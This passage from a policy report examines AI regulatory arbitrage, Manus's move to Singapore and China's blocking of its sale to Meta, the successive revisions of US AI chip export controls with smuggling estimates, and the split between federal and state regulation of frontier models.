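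Narrower studies find clearer effects. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that stricter US clean-air rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by about 5%, though not especially in developing countries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen studied trade in used batteries, which are much easier to move than refineries. After a stricter US limit on airborne lead took effect in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and low birth weight became more common near Mexican recycling plants.

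These results may also depend on existing minimum standards. Peter Swire, a law professor, argued that competition among US states would cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its environmental minimums. *The Race to the Middle* predicts instead that states will converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies want familiar rules and partly because a state with unusual ones risks federal intervention.

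### The Brussels Effect

A large market can also push standards up. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to set standards that companies follow worldwide, even if no other government adopts them. Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market is so large that firms won't give it up.
- The government has the expertise and penalties to enforce its rules.
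- The government prefers stricter rules than others do.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
- Firms can't make separate versions for different markets, or would find it too expensive.

A firm complies with European rules in Europe because the market is large and its consumers do not move. Whether it follows the same rules elsewhere depends on the cost of making a separate version. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them.

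AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer that must change its training for Europe may prefer to sell the changed model everywhere. Switching off a feature for European users costs much less. Rules about training should therefore spread more readily than rules about labels or age checks. The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, but this alone doesn't make them follow it in other markets.

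### A model of firms and governments

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or increase enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies may then withdraw from the market.

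A country can end up with no regulation, general compliance, compliance by some firms and evasion by others, or firms withdrawing. Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010 rather than continue to censor results.

When many governments and companies play at once, the model has four possible global outcomes.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments regulate separately and accept some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
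| International harmonisation | Different rules become so costly that governments agree on common ones | Cooperation on reviewing mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one large market's strict rules worldwide | Apple's USB-C sockets |
| Global fragmentation | Governments insist on full control, and companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on data and foreign AI |

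Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on control over what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate where that brings real economic gains. They think a Brussels Effect for AI is unlikely in the near future. The abstract of Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that tolerates arbitrage has weaker rules, but if it extends its law abroad to stop arbitrage, it may help split the world market.

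The model gives no probabilities, and its four outcomes are so broad that almost any future would fit one of them. It is mainly useful as a reminder that governments can respond to a move, which a simple calculation of the gains from relocating leaves out. A firm may pay to relocate, and the government may then change the rule to cover its new position. The United States responded this way to Chinese companies that rented American chips in overseas data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

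### AI companies threaten more than they leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, where the attorney general was reviewing the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied planning to leave and later promised the state it would stay.

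Companies can easily threaten to leave a jurisdiction. Officials can't see how much profit a company would lose by leaving, so they may make concessions to one that would have stayed anyway. A threat to leave a market as large as the EU deserves little weight unless compliance would consume most of the profit the company makes there.

AI companies have withheld products from strict jurisdictions, usually for a limited time. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then added privacy notices and age checks and returned about four weeks later. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold new AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, but it released most of them there the following spring. Meta withheld an AI model that could process images from the EU in 2024, citing the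 unpredictability of European regulation.

European users went without some products for months, but the companies kept their other European business, and the laws in dispute mostly concerned privacy and competition. The delays therefore don't show how companies would respond to an AI safety statute.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, the AI company with the best-documented move, seems to have left China mainly because of US investment rules and US-China tensions. It makes an AI agent that can do tasks such as coding an app or market research, and it grew out of companies registered in Beijing. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated its parent company in Singapore,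 which let it bypass US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Many other Chinese companies had made the same move to reduce their exposure to US-China tensions, according to *China blocks foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

The move seemed to have worked. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Manus had annualized revenue of $100 million by the end of 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

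China began its official review of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). On 27 April, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the office gave no reasons in its one-line statement, and that Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta. Meta maintained that the deal had complied fully with the law.

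China could enforce the decision against a Singapore company partly because it still had power over the company's founders. The *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country. Singapore did not try to protect the deal. Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said it was not for Singapore to decide whether a technology company could leave its home country, according to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026).

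The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta began to reverse the purchase by barring Manus staff from its internal data systems at the start of June. Later that month, the newspaper's *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a $2 billion buyback plan involving early investors such as Tencent. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

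In August Manus announced that it would separate from Meta and delete some user data going back to late December, according to the AFP report *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By early September it was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

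Relocating changed how American investment rules applied to Manus, since that depended on whether it counted as a Chinese company. Manus remained subject to Chinese law because Chinese officials apparently cared more about where its technology and developers had come from than about where the company was based.

China then made its rules on leaving more explicit. New regulations that took effect on 1 July linked outbound investment to national security. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling AI services to foreigners. Exporters had to register certain technology transfers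 immediately, even though the consultation ran until 15 November.

The proposal also covers sales like Manus's more directly. Rong (2026), in the Chinese commentary *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that it would restrict transfers of ownership, licences to use intellectual property abroad, and changes of corporate control that involve foreigners. It would restrict a large model's core technology if the model reached 10²⁶ computing operations, had two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Technology that a company had already released openly would be exempt, so a developer could lawfully avoid the control by publishing its model.

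Chinese founders still have reasons to move to Singapore. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) quotes Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur in Singapore, as saying that founders were largely unfazed and knew they would still have to obey Chinese law on talent and data. But many investors concluded that companies may no longer be able to relocate to Singapore and then sell themselves to an American technology giant.

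### Does AI regulation drive firms out?

People who think strict regulation drives firms away can point to the EU's data protection regulation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that it led about a third of available apps to leave Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps earn little, so even a modest compliance cost can exceed their profit. AI start-ups may face the same problem. Counts of relocations will also miss part of the effect, because they exclude founders who start a company in San Francisco instead of Paris. Lancieri and colleagues write that the Trump administration's repeal of AI safety measures in January 2025 may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States.

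Abiri takes the opposite view, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Abiri adds that companies say well-designed governance helps them develop products faster. This argument has two weaknesses. Large regulated markets attract investment because they have customers, skilled workers and capital, so the investment doesn't show that their rules are attractive. Much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation, and software developers can move more easily than factories.

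The evidence better supports a narrower concern about small firms and mobile activities leaving. Threats to leave probably give governments little reason to weaken market-access rules for large AI developers. Governments have more reason to issue research permits quickly and keep fixed compliance costs low for small companies.

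## Why have US controls on AI chips been rewritten so often?

Manus moved its headquarters to change which investment rules applied to it. Chinese AI developers who want American chips have had other options. Each version of the US export controls has depended on something companies could change, such as how quickly a chip calculates, how quickly it exchanges data with other chips or which country it is in. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly rewritten the rules in response. Since 2025 the government has also loosened and tightened them as part of its trade dealings with China.

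Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which do most of the arithmetic in training and running large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the controls quickly because export-control law exempts it from most public comment and court review.

| Date | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China chips that exceeded limits on both calculation and link speed | Nvidia sold versions with slower links, the A800 and H800 |
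| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test and covered slower chips | Nvidia designed the H20; smuggling grew |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need | Huawei used stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide limits in the AI Diffusion Rule | The next administration never enforced them |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Dealers in China sold more smuggled chips |
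| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | China discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Began considering licences for the much faster H200 | A small share of the permitted chips reached China |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in foreign data centres | Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to halt some shipments to Southeast Asia |

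### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). Chips store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and they calculate faster when they use fewer bits and accept less precision. TPP adjusts for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

If a chip can work at several precisions, BIS uses the highest TPP. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The older H100 has the same TPP, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores &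 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP.

The last column of the table uses the limit in the November 2026 rule.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About 5,070 |
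| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 330 |

TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference, the work of running a trained model. To produce each word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that it is 20% faster at inference.

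### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule covered chips that calculated fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold versions in China, the A800 and H800, that kept the same main calculating speed but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links hinder training one model across thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

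BIS closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule removed the link-speed test and added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips to do the work of a single large one.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The rule covered most data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and the H20 has 2,368. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Dividing the H20's TPP by its 814 square millimetres of silicon gives a density of 2.9. Lotus had designed the export version of Notes to fit the 40-bit encryption limit in much the same way.

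In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to let China use it for AI, she would control it the next day. The H20, one such chip, stayed legal for another 16 months. China imported almost $18 billion worth in that time, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The group equates their combined computing power to that of about 220,000 H100s, which implies roughly 1.5 million H20s.

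In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which stopped sales. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that dealers smuggled more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. Many of these were B200s, which are far more powerful than the H20. Some buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally may therefore have turned to smuggled B200s.

### Third countries and the AI Diffusion Rule

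By 2023 a company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary abroad. It could still rent the chips remotely, because only data crossed a border and the export rules did not apply. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

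Renting chips abroad was jurisdictional arbitrage and generally lawful, whereas buying them through a company in a third country and then sending them to China without a licence is evasion. The two are hard to separate in practice because the same intermediary can do both.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to deal with all third countries at once. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could get chips fairly freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained almost shut out. Most other countries each faced a default cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although approved data-centre companies could exceed it.

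SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the caps would hurt data-centre developers in places such as Malaysia, India and Brazil. The research firm also thought the caps might not reduce total shipments much, because large American cloud companies could take over the projects or build elsewhere.

The rule also created the first US export control on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if their developers had kept the weights private. A developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights, but that would also have made them available to China.

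On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also deleted the entry for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those 18 months, the control on weights remained in the regulations but had no practical effect. No US export rule now singles out model weights. China proposed its own control on them, at the same 10²⁶ threshold, in October 2026.

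### From security to trade

The administration agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to talks with China over rare-earth minerals. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China.

A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, so the revenue-sharing arrangement is hard to justify under a national security law. It also conflicts with the Export Control Reform Act, which bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The government could have called the payments voluntary, and the companies had little reason to sue because they wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published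 no rule requiring the payment. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and the government would take 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the export part of this policy into effect in January. BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

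The conditions protect American customers as well as security. Tom's Hardware reports that exporters must show that they have met US demand, that no American order will be late, and that they will ship no more than half as much of a product to China as to the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

The testing requirement helps the government collect its share because it forces the chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, to enter the United States before they go to China. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of chips that included the H200, but exempted chips for use in American data centres. The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which the Supreme Court's ruling against the IEEPA tariffs did not affect.

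This turned a charge for exporting into a duty on importing. Neither the ban on licence fees nor the constitutional ban on export taxes mentions import duties. A court might still ask whether a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax. But the companies paying it are again ones that want the government to approve their licences, so they are unlikely to challenge it.

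*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that policy changes could reduce the performance gap set by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is about the reduction one would expect if the H200 replaced the H20 as the best chip China can buy.

Chips and chip rules have also become bargaining items in the trade talks. IFP notes that Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of, so that a company could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through such a subsidiary. In November 2025 the United States suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a truce in which China suspended controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion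 of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, without mentioning the talks. If the rule was needed to address a security risk in September 2025, suspending it left that risk in place.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS finally restricted the renting of advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule applies to the chips themselves rather than treating cloud computing as an export. It requires a licence to export or transfer them if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

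"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the level in the abandoned control on model weights. A Chinese company could use a cluster of this size to adapt or run a model, but not to train a leading one in a reasonable time.

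Chips in several data centres count toward the same limit if the operator links the sites to work as one. A company might therefore lawfully rent from several unconnected sites, each below the limit, although these are a poor substitute for one large cluster for training a single model. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

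The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If the data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that served such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies had relied on BIS's published position since 2009.

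The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos in an app. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the exemption carries reporting and due-diligence conditions. These will matter because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell which a customer is doing.

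A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if the supplier makes the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The exclusion has a security purpose, because BIS can investigate American companies more easily, but it also favours American business. The restriction on serving Chinese companies applies to American operators as well.

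Commerce lists import restrictions among the penalties it may impose on countries that tolerate evasion of chip export controls. The government has also used a tariff to raise money from the chip exports it permits.

BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had drafted the rule and told BIS to issue it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to these bodies for comment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had obstructed action for months. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the unusual announcement showed that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. The administration had shifted the decision to other officials but still issued the rule in BIS's name. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce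 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce could therefore cite export-control law to skip prior notice and comment.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Senators urged Commerce on 12 November to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use, a firmer basis than regulating the service through the chip.

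On 5 December 2026 the main controls stood as follows.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips going to China or to Chinese companies abroad | In force |
| Case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips | In force |
| Licences for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP | In force, with 90 days for existing services |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies |
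| AI Diffusion Rule's country caps and control on model weights | Rescinded |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so it may revise the controls again.

### How many chips have reached China?

There are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the total. Epoch AI compares its estimate with two others, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. SemiAnalysis has published a fourth. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

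| Source | What it covers | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk's Zakaria | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China by November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

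Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false, then raised it on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling. The result was about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sold and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed dealers. This gave about 700,000.

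The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Alleged diversions involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed also make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, and neither allegation has been proved. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

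The SemiAnalysis figure first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the firm's own model, which tracks where chips are made and where they go. The figure leaves out chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Only paying subscribers can see the details, so outsiders can't check most of the calculation. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers almost a year more.

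Nanos and colleagues later published supporting trade data. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the difference consists of servers that travelled through other countries. Many were ordinary servers that need no licence. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. The firm found at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

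Some of these expensive servers could have contained licensed H200s. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. At eight chips per server and $400,000 per server, they would be worth about $2 billion, so legal sales probably don't explain most of the $11 billion, although the data can't show which chips the servers contained.

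Direct documentary evidence covers much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It counted only chips named explicitly in the available records and considers the result almost certainly an underestimate. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports documentary evidence about some of the buyers.

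These estimates all exclude rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's supply. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Legal sales have added less than the rules allow. IFP (2026) calculated that the H200 rule could permit up to a million chips, and a November headline in EconoTimes said more than 879,000 AI chips had been approved for China. Pressure from Chinese officials to buy domestic chips may explain why so few had arrived.

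### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had accounted for "substantially" all of them after visits to more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

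The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department took over after an inspection in Singapore in June 2025. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the handling of the case. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. He had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed it was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied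 with the controls.

### Do leaky controls still slow Chinese developers?

Huang has argued for looser controls, saying that American companies competing abroad help hold back Chinese rivals. If Chinese developers can smuggle or rent chips anyway, strict rules may mainly reduce American companies' sales and give Huawei a protected market. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that poorly designed ones damage American interests. The controls' results so far also look modest. In November, senators cited estimates that Chinese AI is six to nine months behind American AI, and some estimates of the gap are as short as 90 days.

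Supporters reply that the controls should be judged against what Chinese developers would have had without them. IFP estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. With unrestricted H200 exports, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP favours tight controls, and its 31-fold figure assumes no smuggling, which the smuggling estimates rule out.

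Prices are better evidence that the controls still restrict supply. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would not pay this much, or accept chips without a warranty, if they could easily get equivalents at home. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Even with smuggling, the controls raise costs for Chinese developers, though least for those with the best connections.

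The controls may be holding back Chinese developers even if their models lag only slightly behind American ones. Developers can offset a shortage of chips by writing more efficient software, renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American models. The lag therefore reflects these efforts as well as the controls, and nobody can observe how small it would have been with free access to chips.

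The argument about Huawei depends on how soon it could replace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind. So for the next few years, selling more Nvidia chips to China would probably add far more to Chinese computing power than take away from Huawei.

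## Who regulates AI models in the United States?

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can buy but put few duties on an American company that has already trained a model. No federal agency has general authority over such models, and Congress has passed no law on their safety. The main binding rules for the most capable systems, usually called frontier models, come from California, and rules from New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to move this authority to the federal government, but they have not yet passed a statute that overrides state AI laws or won a court ruling against one.

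| Venue | What it can require of a developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures | Published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | California's law is in force; New York's and Illinois's start in January |
| Congress | Almost anything the Constitution allows; it can also override state rules | No statute on frontier models |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Truthful claims about products, and an end to unfair practices | Has proposed a statement against some state laws |
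| Commerce Department | Licences for chip exports; model tests only if the developer agrees | No binding safety rule for models |
| Pentagon | Contract terms, for companies that want defence work | Bars Anthropic's model, Claude, from defence work |
| Courts | Compliance with existing law; damages for people whom a product harms | Divided over Anthropic |

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, the same threshold as the abandoned export control on model weights. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within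 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 doesn't let California block a model's release or order a particular test, so companies largely write the standards that the state then holds them to. The law also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules for developers on the risks it covers, much as other states have barred local rules on drones.

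New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. Companies above the same revenue threshold will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds a stronger check and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its framework, which officials can't learn by reading the framework.

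Developers complain about a patchwork of state rules, as drone companies do about city rules. The complaint is fairly weak for these three laws, because a company that meets the strictest deadline and the audit requirement will have done most of what each law requires. It is stronger for the many other state AI laws, which cover hiring, chatbots, training data and faked images, and have less in common.

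### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, but governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Supporters then failed to get a similar moratorium into the annual defence bill.

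President Trump turned to the agencies instead. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave four of them separate tasks:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The FCC had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state rules.
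- The FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs.

An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law the way states could cancel their cities' drone bans. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but an executive order is only an instruction to federal officials. An agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject.

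Each of the four tasks therefore depends on some other source of law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. It could argue that a state is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made this argument harder in 2023 by upholding California's rules on how pigs are raised, including in other states, for pork sold in California. The broadband condition is doubtful because Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the programme in 2021, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on grants to states to be clear. The FCC would have to show that a law about communications covers AI models.

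So far, the order has put pressure on states more than it has changed the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order itself, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed FTC statement as the main attempts to override state laws, but does not include an FCC rule. New York enacted its law days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed seven months later, so the threat to broadband funding did not deter either state.

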